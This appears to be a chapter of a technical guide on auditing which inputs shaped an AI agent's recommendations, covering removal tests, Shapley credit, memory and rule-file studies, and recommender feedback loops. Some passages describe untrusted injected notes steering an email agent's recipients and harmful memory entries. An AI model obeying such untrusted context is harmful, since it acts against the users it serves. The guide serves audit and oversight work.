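Line matching does worse because a long document has more chances to match by accident. A web page here had roughly 1,000 to 6,000 sentences, while the user's prompt had two or three. Suppose the true source is a sentence in the prompt, and each unrelated web sentence has a 1 in 2,000 chance of scoring higher. With 3,000 independent web sentences, the probability that at least one of them wins is:

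1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^3,000 ≈ 78%

The best-window method reduces this bias because each document, however long, contributes only one candidate to the final comparison. Line matching found at least as many of the sentences that came from the web, but it also wrongly attributed many others to it. An auditor should expect the same bias when comparing a 200-token memory entry with a long manual.

These results are a weak basis for relying on the software. The sample is small, and the labels were for sentences written by a different model from the three in the table. Hou and colleagues don't explain how they carried the labels over. "Accuracy" here means identifying the right type of source, so a correct result wouldn't show which of two web pages a sentence came from. Accuracy was 0.55 to 0.63 in replays of longer sessions. Hou and colleagues work at Lenovo and have a patent application covering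 the method, so an independent test would be valuable.

The confidence scores are also unreliable for identifying a particular type of source. For two of the models, the scores differed from actual accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average. In seven of ten simulated sessions, the software identified the user's question as the source instead of the correct web page, probably because a question and its answer share many words.

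Even perfect matching would show only that two items resemble each other, not that one influenced the other. For example, it would miss the false memory entry about Windows, because the delete command contained none of the entry's text. Wang and colleagues call links "candidates" if they show only that content could have passed from one item to another.

### Removal tests

A removal test takes out one input, runs the step again and compares the results. Testing every sentence of a long context this way needs a run for each. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number of runs by removing several sentences at once:

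1. Split the context into parts, such as sentences.
2. Remove a random selection, and calculate how likely the model is to produce the original response from what remains.
3. Repeat with other selections.
4. Fit a formula that predicts this likelihood by adding a weight for each part present. The weight is the part's influence score.

In one example, 32 random selections were enough for a context of 98 sentences, since only a few of those sentences affected the response. The method needs the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which many closed services don't supply. It also assumes that the effects of the parts add up, which fails when two parts repeat each other.

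Later methods try to avoid some of the runs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also trains a simpler model to predict the effects of removal. *MaxShapley* (2025) has a model judge which sources support each key point of an answer, and divides the credit accordingly. This takes less computation but measures only support, so a note that changed the answer without supporting any of its key points would get no credit.

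*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) combines removal tests with citations, giving each document one of four labels based on whether the model cited it and whether removing it changed the response. In the paper's worked example, one cited document had little influence, while seven uncited ones counted as influential. The threshold is the median influence or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher, so about half the documents may count as influential even if all the effects are small. Faizan and Alharthi didn't run removal tests on the full set of 7,405 questions, and they point out that a document with no visible effect may still have changed the probabilities behind the answer.

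The auditor may also need to find the step where an agent settled on a recommendation. Shah's method keeps the earlier steps fixed, has the model make one decision again, and lets the run continue from there. Repeating this many times shows how often the outcome changes.

Redoing an early decision means redoing all the later ones too, so even an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which a new decision still makes a measurable difference. In one example, a customer-service agent wrongly issues a refund, and the chosen step is the agent's decision to do so, just before it calls the refund tool. Shah checked the method only on small artificial processes with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

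### Twenty replays with the note and twenty without

The replay results in this example are invented, like the rest of the database case. The wiki page summarises the design note, so the auditor first leaves the page out of every replay in order to test the note by itself. The agent recommends replacing the library in 18 of 20 replays with the note and in 7 of 20 without it:

Difference: 18/20 − 7/20 = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

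Standard error: √(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.35 × 0.65/20) ≈ 0.126

95% interval: 0.55 ± 1.96 × 0.126, or about 0.30 to 0.80

This simple formula works best with larger samples. Wilson limits suit small samples better and give an interval of about 0.25 to 0.73. Both intervals exclude zero, so the note very probably made the recommendation more likely. To estimate the difference to within 0.10, the auditor would need about 122 replays of each kind.

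The agent recommends the change 90% of the time with the note and 35% without it, so at least 55 of every 90 recommendations made with the note, or 61%, depended on it. The auditor can't tell whether the team's original recommendation was one of them.

Removing the 3,000-token note also shortens the context and moves everything after the note. As a control, the auditor replaces the note with a neutral text of the same length, such as a design note about the product's login page. If the agent then recommends the change in 8 of 20 replays, the note's content explains most of the drop. If it does so in 17 of 20, the shorter context probably caused most of the drop. A note praising the old library would not work as a control, because it would give the agent a new argument.

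The auditor should decide beforehand which inputs to test. If the agent opened thirty files that had no influence, and the auditor tested each one with a 95% interval, one or two would probably appear to matter by chance.

### Copies that hide an effect

Now the auditor puts the wiki page back and tests all four combinations:

| | Wiki page included | Wiki page removed |
|---|---|---|
| Design note included | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
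| Design note removed | 17 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

Removing only the note from the original context lowers the number of recommendations from 19 to 17. The difference in proportions is 0.10, with an interval from about −0.08 to 0.28. Removing only the page lowers the number from 19 to 18. Removing both lowers it to 7, so an auditor who tested the documents only one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

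Under the scope agreement, the recommendation fails if it disappears in more than half of the replays that omit the note and the page. It disappears in 13 of 20, or 65%, so it fails. But the 95% interval for that share is about 43% to 82%, which includes 50%, so the parties should also have agreed on a number of replays.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found the same problem in real documents. They looked at questions that a model had answered correctly and whose key fact appeared in several places, such as a chart and the sentence describing it. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct when the researchers hid only the source listed in the benchmark, but not when they hid every known copy. These figures come from only 25 to 32 answers per model, all chosen because a copy existed.

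ContextCite divided the credit among the copies, so the listed source received about a third of the score of a source without copies. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the equivalent problem with whole agents. An agent can appear to contribute nothing because a duplicate does the same work when that agent is removed.

The remedy is to remove all the copies together. Yuan and colleagues built a detector to find them, and hiding the copies it found had 78% of the effect of hiding every annotated copy. But the detector found only about half of the pages that contained copies. In the database case, the lineage already links the wiki page to the note, so the auditor knows to remove both.

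Altering the values might show which copy the agent used, which removal can't. The auditor could change the estimate to five weeks in the note and six weeks in the wiki page, then see which figure appears in the recommendation. The conflict between the two documents might itself affect the result, so the auditor should repeat the test with the figures swapped. The auditor should also replace the original value everywhere it appears. Abbas and colleagues at first left the old values in document titles, which roughly doubled their estimate of how often models answered from memory.

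### Dividing credit between inputs

If two inputs overlap, the *Shapley value* is a way to share the credit. It takes each input's contribution in every order in which someone could add the inputs, then averages the results. In the database case, adding the note first raises the recommendation rate by 0.55, and adding it after the wiki page raises it by 0.10. Adding the page first raises the rate by 0.50, and adding it second raises it by 0.05:

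Note: (0.55 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.325

Wiki page: (0.50 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.275

These add up to 0.60, the effect of adding both documents. The page's share shouldn't count as support from a second source, because both documents have the same independent root for the three-week estimate.

The same calculation works for inputs that matter only in combination. In one of Shah's artificial examples, the run failed only if two steps both went wrong. The method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45, and almost nothing to a step that played no part. Testing each step separately counted some of the effect twice.

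The number of combinations doubles with each added input, so eight inputs have 256 combinations and thirty have more than a billion. Shah therefore estimates the values from a random sample of orders. An auditor can also group related documents and test each group as one input.

### Changing only the source label

None of these tests establishes claim 5, that an input was allowed to influence the decision. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to being told where information came from. For example, a user asks an email agent to send a contract to Alice, but the context also contains an old address and an untrusted note naming other recipients.

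They built 450 tasks of this kind, writing 250 themselves and adapting 200 from two existing benchmarks. Each task tested three choices: which tool to call, and what to enter in two of its fields. In the main experiment, they added one statement to the context that either supported the correct choice or named a competing one. They labelled the statement as either trusted and current or untrusted and external, keeping its wording and position the same under both labels.

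For four open-weight models, they measured how the added statement changed the log-odds of the correct choice, summed over its tokens:

| Added statement | Labelled trusted | Labelled untrusted | Size of the label's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the correct choice | +0.448 | −0.052 | 0.448 + 0.052 = 0.500 |
| Names a competing choice | −2.079 | −1.098 | 2.079 − 1.098 = 0.981 |

Subtracting the two effects gives 0.981 − 0.500 = 0.481, with a 95% interval from 0.413 to 0.550. The label mattered more for competing statements, but the comparison uses different statements, so it can't establish why. In a cleaner check, Liao and colleagues changed only the label on a competing statement already in the context. The trusted label lowered the log-odds by 1.15 more than the untrusted label.

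Labelling a competing statement as untrusted reduced its effect but didn't eliminate it. For a one-token choice, a fall of 1.098 in log-odds cuts the odds to about a third.

The effect on choices was smaller. Across five models and 6,750 pairs, switching the label changed the choice in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% of those with a supporting one. The gap between these rates ranged from 0.2 to 8.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

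When the label on a competing statement changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of choices went from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. When the competing statement was untrusted, adding an explicit instruction about which sources had authority reduced the error rate from 14.9% to 9.5%, but the benefit varied widely and one model did not improve.

### When good evidence disappears

Unauthorised text may have no visible effect until better evidence is missing. To test this, Liao and colleagues compared three versions of each context:

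- Full: all the evidence.
- Mixed: one piece of valid evidence removed.
- Clean: the same piece removed, along with all unauthorised text that competed with the correct choice.

In 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons (95% interval 2.1% to 3.0%), the model chose correctly with the full and clean contexts but wrongly with the mixed one. In one baggage task, for example, the user had authorised two bags, but an old preference was for four. Qwen3-4B chose two with the full context, four when the user's authorisation was removed, and two again when the old preference was also removed.

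This pattern includes only changes in one direction. With the simplest prompt, Qwen3-4B made errors in 27.4% of the mixed contexts and 27.3% of the clean ones, so keeping the unauthorised text must have prevented almost as many errors as it caused.

Liao and colleagues also scored every combination of eight pieces of evidence in each task. Combinations containing unauthorised text had more influence than expected by chance when other evidence was missing, but not when the context was nearly complete. A stricter comparison with similar competing text reversed the result, so this part of the study doesn't show that the lack of authorisation caused the effect.

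Deciding whether evidence was authorised takes some judgement. Three outside annotators labelled 2,400 combinations of evidence and choice, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.608 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Their final labels matched the researchers' in 78.9% of cases. For claim 5, an auditor should therefore write down which sources may decide which parts of an action before replaying anything.

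The study's percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents go wrong, because the researchers deliberately put competing evidence into the tasks, and the mixed and clean contexts sometimes lacked enough information to determine the answer. The stated source was also only a line of text, so the study doesn't show how models treat text that comes from an actual search or memory system. An auditor could use the same method on a deployed agent by labeling the design note "written by this agent" in one run and "written by the engineering team" in another, then comparing the recommendations.

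### When a replay isn't a fair comparison

If the vendor has changed or withdrawn the model, a replay tests a different system. The auditor should first replay the original context several times without changes to see how often the newer model makes the same recommendation. If it rarely does, removing the note from the context will reveal little about the original model. Even if it usually does, the auditor can report the effect of removing the note only for the newer model.

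Because of randomness, replaying the same inputs through an unchanged model can produce different outputs. Shah explains that a hosted model's outputs can vary even at temperature 0, because the way a server groups requests affects its arithmetic. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol identical inputs twice, 3% of its answers to control questions changed between right and wrong. Shah found that a model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed random seed, reproduced its output exactly. For models run in other ways, the auditor should report how often unchanged replays lead to the same action.

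Pairing the replays reduces the noise. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting harmful memory entries, starts two runs from the same saved state of the agent and its tools, with the same random seed. One run has the suspect entry, and the other has a version that leaves out the suspected cause of harm but keeps the harmless task content. The method repeats this three times and takes a majority vote. *TRACER* (2026) also uses three paired seeds, to measure the effect of keeping a tool's full output in the context.

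Live tools cause further problems because a search may return new results, and a replayed agent could send an email a second time. The auditor should supply the recorded tool results and block all outside actions. But if the agent acts differently in the replay, it may request a file that it never opened in the original run. The auditor then needs a snapshot of the files from the time of the original run, or has to stop the replay at that request.

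An agent's runs can diverge very quickly after a change. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed a web agent's chosen action from its options at the first step. At the second step, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of cases, and the pages they had reached shared about half their words. After that, it is hard to tell which differences come from the change and which from later events.

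*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids this by keeping everything before one decision fixed and changing only the context for that decision. This comparison takes less compute and is easier to interpret, but it can miss the context's effects on earlier steps. If the design note led the agent to look up the vendor's documentation, replaying the final step without the note would still include that documentation and would understate the note's influence. If the budget allows, the auditor should also replay the run from the point where the agent first read the note.

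The model may also detect that someone has altered its context. In the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, 25.7% of Qwen2.5-14B's records contained the false value, the original value and an objection to the source. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer never produced this combination, so the problem may be greater with the much larger models that run today's agents. The auditor should choose plausible alterations and read the responses, because an automatic count of recommendations could miss these objections.

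## How much self-produced context matters

An audit might find that 42% of an agent's context traces back to the agent itself, as in the database case. The team can't judge how worried to be from that percentage alone.

There is a strong case for not worrying about self-produced context. An agent that ignored everything it had written would have to relearn the layout of the code, repeat failed experiments and rerun slow tests. If it measured something last month and nothing relevant has changed, the measurement is as good as one a person took. A function that passes a thorough set of tests works regardless of who wrote it. Reusing such material saves money and lets the agent build on earlier work.

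The argument for worrying about self-produced context is that it can contain claims nobody checked. An agent may write a guess in a note and mistake it for a finding in the next session. An engineer might remember having been unsure, but the agent has only the text. It then acts on the guess and leaves behind code and records that fit it. When it later summarises those records, it may reach the same guess again, now with apparent evidence. If the guess was wrong, deleting the original note no longer removes the error.

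Each case is right about some kinds of text, and researchers have tested several of them.

### Rule files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rule files help coding agents complete tasks. Each agent worked without a rule file, with one it had generated using its own setup command, or with one the project's developers had committed. Of the 438 tasks, 300 came from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of issues in popular Python projects, and 138 came from CTXBench, which the researchers built from 12 lesser-known projects. Only the CTXBench projects had rule files committed by their developers. An agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests.

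| Model, on CTXBench | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither developer-written nor model-written files made a statistically significant difference compared with having no file, although the developer-written files did significantly better than the model-written ones. On SWE-bench Lite, model-written files lowered average success by half a percentage point.

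Cost rose more clearly. Model-written files raised the cost of tasks by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBench, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. (The paper lists 19% as the maximum, but its cost table has a 42% rise for GPT-5.2, so 19% is probably the average.) The agents generally followed the instructions, ran more tests and read more files, but the descriptions of the code they were given didn't help them find the relevant parts any sooner.

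Most of what the agents wrote in these files was already in the projects' documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted that documentation, the model-written files improved success by 2.7% on average and beat the developers' files. They left Claude Code out of this test because of its cost. An auditor who finds a generated rule file should therefore check what other information the agent had. The file probably made little difference to success in a well-documented project, but it may have been the agent's main source in a poorly documented one.

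Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, investigated why context files barely change success rates. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, worked on tasks from three Python projects. They worked with no rule file, with the project's AGENTS.md in the prompt, or with wiki pages to consult when needed. Across 288 scored runs, Claude Code's pass rates under these three conditions were 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6%, respectively, and Codex's were 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%.

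Khatri then examined the failures that came closest to passing. One task required the agent to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that reacted only after a request failed. In another, the agent learned the correct rule from the code but connected the check wrongly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill, while a rule file mainly supplies knowledge about the project. In 36 further runs on these two tasks, neither the rule file nor the wiki pages raised the number of passes.

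The explanation is plausible, but the experiment was small. With 17 tasks, it had only a 57% chance of detecting an effect as large as 30 percentage points. Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point effect with 80% probability would take 120 to 200 tasks.

### Why another study found gains

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured speed and token use by running Codex on 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, or 29%, and median output fell from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens, or 17%. Median total tokens, most of them input, rose by about 1%. The researchers checked 50 of the results to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but they didn't measure whether its code was correct.

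Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different outcomes. A rule file could help an agent reach the same result sooner without making it more likely to succeed. This may have happened in Khatri's experiment, where one project's file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and finished 23% faster. But this comparison covers only five tasks, and Codex was no faster with the file.

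The studies still disagree about how the files affect effort. In the CTXBench runs, GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens when given the developers' files. Lulla and colleagues used a coding version of the same model and found a drop in output tokens, which normally include reasoning. They limited their tasks to changes of at most 100 lines and chose rule files that covered the project's purpose, structure and conventions. Either choice could explain the difference, but neither team tested that.

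Another explanation, from Khatri, is that a rule file can change the result only on tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent, and that these tasks differ between agents. Of the 15 tasks that both agents in his study attempted, six were borderline for exactly one of them. This may well account for some disagreements, but Khatri describes the CTXBench study's agents as Claude-based, although three of the four models came from other companies.

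The studies suggest that a rule file is more likely to change how an agent works than whether it succeeds. They don't show that rule files are harmless when an agent makes recommendations. A recommendation to replace a library, unlike a coding task, may have no tests that can expose a bad instruction.

### Reusing scored attempts

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for letting agents reuse their own work. In its tests, an agent tried each problem 50 or 100 times, and a separate program scored every attempt. The problems were machine-learning competitions and tasks to make code run faster on graphics processors. The tests used three models, including two from the GPT-6 family.

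The baseline agent could see only its most recent attempts, about six on average. With a method called *folding*, it could also see a short digest of each earlier attempt and open the full record. This improved results for every model on both benchmarks, by an average of 8.6%. A single running summary of the older attempts improved results by only 0.3%.

Folding and the running summary both used about 12,100 tokens of context and summaries written by a model, but folding kept each attempt separate, with its strategy and outcome. An auditor should therefore be more concerned about a merged summary than about an equally long list of individual results, even if merging hid no sources.

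The agent also wrote general lessons for itself. Keeping all of them gave results 2.1% better than keeping none. Deleting lessons the agent hadn't selected in five straight attempts added another 4.1%. Turning successful lessons into permanent rules added 3.0%, and Tam and colleagues suggest that some rules stayed in force after the solution had changed and their original conditions no longer applied.

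### Reusing experience on other tasks

Experience is harder to reuse on a different problem. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, gave agents 99 bugs to fix and a collection of 300 records of solved tasks. Their system, also called REM, condensed each record from 55,000–170,000 tokens to about 270, covering where the fault was, what caused it, how to fix it and how to check the fix. If one of the agent's tests failed, REM also showed the agent the edits from the earlier task, then removed them after one step.

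With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate rose from 24.9% to 27.6%. That increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22), but cost fell by 17% and the average run was about three minutes shorter. The form of the context mattered as well as its relevance. Even when the researchers supplied the record the benchmark lists as relevant, the agent fixed 24.2% of the bugs with the raw transcript and 23.2% with a prose summary. The transcript also raised the cost by 70%.

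The two strongest models, which each fixed more than 47% of the bugs without memory, scored 2.0 to 9.1 percentage points lower with it, depending on the form of memory. They did worse even when given the listed record, so poor retrieval doesn't explain the loss. Chen and colleagues think the advice displaced reasoning that would have found the fault anyway. They ran each model only once under most conditions, but the result is a reason not to assume that stored experience is harmless to better models.

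The records came with the benchmark, and the agents' own runs were never added to them. The experiment therefore can't show whether errors build up as an agent keeps learning from its own runs.

### Keeping records or keeping conclusions

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, did let agents learn from their own runs, over ten rounds. Three open models worked on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. The researchers compared four kinds of memory:

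| What the agent kept | Average success |
|---|---|
| Records of its actions and their outcomes | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries that it had inferred | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records only, with temporary guidance written for each task where useful | 59.9% |

Averaged over nine combinations of model and benchmark, the agent did best when it drew fresh conclusions from its records and then discarded them. In a more direct test of four combinations, storing the conclusions for later tasks lowered the success rate in all four. The largest drop was from 54.7% to 26.7%, with Llama-4-Scout on the household tasks. The more capable Qwen3-Coder-Next fell only from 96.0% to 92.7% on the same tasks.

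Agents that used stored conclusions still did better than ReAct, a standard agent design without memory between tasks, which averaged 40.6% on the same benchmarks. An auditor who finds that an agent relied on its own old rules therefore can't infer that it would have done better with no memory.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose *error reproduction* to explain how a mistake might outlast the rule that contained it. The agent follows a bad rule, the harness records what it did, and the agent later derives a new rule from that record. In the database case, an agent that wrote workarounds because of a mistaken belief about the old library could later cite them as evidence for that belief. The researchers found an association between earlier and later rules that fits this mechanism, but it doesn't prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

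This method reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the stored records can still contain actions influenced by an old mistake. An auditor who deletes a faulty note should therefore also look for code, tests and logs that resulted from following it.

### What happens when nobody checks

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of checking by varying which of an agent's own runs went into its memory. They used three agents and gave each a starting set of examples. One answered questions about health records by writing code, one planned driving routes, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices.

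| New runs that the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched known correct results | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On the health records and driving tasks, the agent did worse with every run stored than with none. Storing only runs that matched the correct results made it much better, more than doubling its score on health records. The agent produced the memories in both cases, so authorship alone can't explain the difference.

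A model's approval was a less reliable check. It worked fairly well for health records, but the driving agent still did worse than it had with no new memories. The strictest check stood in for a human reviewer by comparing each run with the correct answer, which made it better than most real checks. A person who only skims the agent's work would probably catch fewer errors.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the results to the agents' tendency to copy. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not the stored output was correct. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini, but the same tendency appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. All three models are old, and GPT-4o mini is far behind current ones, so the size of the effect may be different today.

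### Errors within a single run

An agent's earlier mistakes can also affect it before it stores anything. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number. On each turn, they named a word and asked the model to add its number to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong.

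The model was less accurate on turn 100 when the history contained more wrong answers. The scoring counted only the latest addition, so an earlier error in the total didn't automatically make the new answer wrong. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfectly accurate when the history was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

Even a small loss of accuracy matters over a long run. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the number of steps an agent has an even chance of completing without an error is:

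H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 34 at 98%, so losing that one percentage point halves the length of work the agent can do without a mistake.

Newer kinds of model may avoid this problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate on turn 100 when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. This is encouraging because many current agents also use reasoning models, but it may not apply to old notes. In the experiment, the word list and all the earlier requests were still in the context, so a model could recalculate the total. An agent that reads a month-old estimate in a later session may have no way to recalculate it.

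The wrong answers were also planted rather than produced by the models, so the experiment shows what happens when errors are attributed to a model, but not how often a model produces errors that it later follows.

### Testing for a preference for machine-written text

A search tool or a model might favour machine-written text because of its style. The agent's notes would then appear in search results more often, or influence the model more, than a colleague's notes with the same content. None of the experiments on rule files, memory or error carry-over isolated this effect.

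An auditor can test for it in the deployment itself:

1. Ask a person to rewrite the design note in their own words without changing any facts, and ask a model to do the same. The model's version shows how much difference rewording makes by itself.
2. Have someone who didn't write either version confirm that they contain the same claims.
3. Run the original search with each version in turn, and compare where it ranks.
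4. Replay the recommendation with each version in the context, leaving out any label that names the author.

If the model's version ranks higher, that suggests the search favours the model's style. If the rank stays the same but the recommendation changes, the more likely cause is the model reading the context. One note isn't enough to support a general conclusion, so the auditor should repeat the test with several notes and several human writers.

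### Grading a finding

The share of self-produced tokens is a poor measure of severity because those tokens could be scored experiments or unsupported guesses. Auditors should instead grade each claim that might have affected the recommendation:

1. Does the recommendation survive without the claim? Remove the claim and every copy of it, then replay. If the recommendation survives, the grade is low. If it doesn't, or if replay is impossible, go to question 2.
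2. Did something outside the system check the claim? This could be a test, a measurement or an informed person. If so, go to question 3. If not, go to question 4.
3. How old is the check, and has anything it depended on changed since? If nothing has changed, the grade is low. If something has, or nobody knows, the grade is medium.
4. Is the claim a fact or a judgement? An unchecked fact is medium, because someone can usually check it directly. An unchecked judgement is high.

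If the grade is low, the auditor only needs to report who wrote the claim. If it is medium, someone should check the claim before the team acts on the recommendation. If it is high, the team should set the recommendation aside until it has evidence from another source.

The second question has the strongest support, because Xiong and colleagues changed only which runs the agent stored and found large differences on two of the three tasks. It also needs the strictest interpretation. An engineer who summarises the design note hasn't checked it, and neither has a second agent that reads the note and agrees. A test that the agent wrote for its own code is a partial check at best, because the test and the code may contain the same misunderstanding.

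The main evidence for distinguishing facts from judgements is the finding that agents did better with records than with stored rules. Leith also found Claude's reported facts more accurate than its diagnoses, but only slightly, so a fact still needs checking if the recommendation depends on it.

The evidence on age is less direct. A claim can become wrong when the code, the library or the team's requirements change, so the auditor should look for those changes rather than judge the claim by its age alone. A year-old measurement of unchanged software may be more reliable than yesterday's measurement of a version the team has since replaced.

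The removal question concerns only the recommendation under audit. An unchecked judgement that made no difference this time could still change the next recommendation, so the team should correct or label it even if its grade is low.

In the database case, suppose the design note also contains the result of a speed test that the agent ran with the team's standard test program, and that the team has since updated the old library.

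| Claim in the design note | Outside check | Fact or judgement | Grade if the recommendation depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code has many workarounds for the old library | None recorded, though anyone can count them | Fact | Medium |
| The old library is slow | Speed test, on a version that the team has replaced | Fact | Medium |
| The switch will take three weeks | None, since the figure came from the vendor's page | Judgement | High |

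With the note and the wiki page removed, the recommendation disappeared in 13 of 20 replays, so the auditor can't give all of their contents a low grade. The auditor should next remove only the three-week estimate from both documents. If the recommendation usually disappears, the estimate gets a high grade, and the team should time a small trial migration before deciding. If the recommendation usually remains, the auditor should test the other two claims, first separately and then together.

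The boundaries between grades are a matter of judgement. A team could reasonably treat every medium grade as high when a decision would be expensive or difficult to reverse.

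## Auditing recommender systems that learn from their own recommendations

In a feed, video app or online shop, the recommender influences the user behaviour it learns from, because clicks on what one version showed help to train the next. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explains that even small distortions can compound as this loop repeats.

The auditor has to separate how much people like an item from how often the recommender showed it. An operator that discarded every click on a recommended item would lose a lot of information about what people like, because those clicks are still real people's choices.

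*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier simulations, from 2018 to 2020, in which small initial biases grew into large imbalances.

### Two equally good products

In a hypothetical example, an online shop shows two products, A and B, 100 times each. Each has a 10% chance of being clicked every time it is shown, but by chance A gets 12 clicks and B gets 8. Two products with the same click rate would differ by at least four clicks about 41% of the time.

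The recommender then favours the leader, and A gets 180 of the next 200 exposures. The expected totals are:

A: 12 + 180 × 0.10 = 30 clicks

B: 8 + 20 × 0.10 = 10 clicks

A now has three times as many clicks, although people like both products equally. Dividing by exposures removes most of the illusion:

A: 30 / 280 = 10.7%

B: 10 / 120 = 8.3%

The remaining gap of 2.4 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of 3.3 points, so these clicks are little evidence that A is better.

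A recommender that ranks products by click rate can still be slow to correct its mistake. After its first 100 exposures, B needs another 300 before its expected click rate reaches 9.5%. Those 300 take 600 exposures across both products if the shop shows them equally often, but 3,000 if B gets only one exposure in ten.

The feedback loop also distorts tests of new models. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that only recommended items receive feedback, which biases the test data as well as the training data. If a new model recommends an item that the old model rarely recommended, the old logs contain few clicks that could show whether users wanted it.

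### Weighting clicks by the probability of exposure

An auditor can correct for unequal exposure by giving more weight to clicks on items that the recommender was unlikely to show. If p is the probability that the recommender would show an item at a given opportunity, each click on it counts as 1/p clicks. Over N opportunities, the estimated click rate is:

rate = (1/N) × Σ (click / p)

In the shop's first 200 opportunities, p was 0.5 for both products. In the next 200, it was 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B:

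A: (12/0.5 + 18/0.9) / 400 = (24 + 20) / 400 = 11%

B: (8/0.5 + 2/0.1) / 400 = (16 + 20) / 400 = 9%

The shop would expect exactly these rates if it had split all 400 exposures evenly and had the same lucky start. The weights remove the effect of favouring A, but they can't remove the luck in the first 200 exposures.

When p is close to zero, the estimate is still right on average but useless in any one audit. Suppose B's probability in the second round had been 0.001. B would have a 98% chance of getting no clicks in that round, which would make its estimated click rate zero. A single click would count as 1,000, giving an impossible click rate of 500%.

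| B's probability of being shown | Expected exposures in 200 opportunities | Standard error of B's estimated click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 180 | 2 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 20 | 7 percentage points |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 71 percentage points |

Analysts often cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but undercounts clicks on rarely shown items. If p is exactly zero, no weight can help. This is common because many recommenders always show the highest-scoring items, so p is zero for every other item.

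The operator therefore has to add randomness in advance, for instance by filling 1% of slots with a random choice from the items under consideration. With 500 such items, each has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of being randomly chosen for a given slot. That may be enough to learn about a large group, such as products from new sellers, but is rarely enough to learn about a single product.

### What to log for each exposure

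A log that contains only clicks would show A beating B by three to one, with no sign of the reason. The operator should save the following for every exposure, whether or not anyone clicked:

| What to save | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The item's position, and whether it came into view | Whether people rejected the item or never scrolled down to it |
| The candidate set (the items the recommender considered) and their scores | Whether B lost to A or was never considered |
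| The probability of being shown | How much weight to give a click |
| The model version, and any experiment the user was part of | Which training data lies behind the recommendation |
| How the user arrived: by recommendation, search or direct link | Whether a purchase followed a recommendation |
| What the user did next | Whether the exposure had any result |

Each exposure also needs an identifier that the software copies into any resulting click or purchase record. Otherwise, the auditor has to match exposures to clicks and purchases by time, which is unreliable if someone has two windows open.

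Candidate sets take up the most space. If each candidate's identifier and score take 12 bytes, a set of 500 takes 6 kilobytes, so a service with 100 million requests a day would store 600 gigabytes daily. Saving the candidates for a random 1% of requests cuts this to 6 gigabytes. That sample is enough to study overall patterns, but the candidate set for any particular recommendation would probably be missing.

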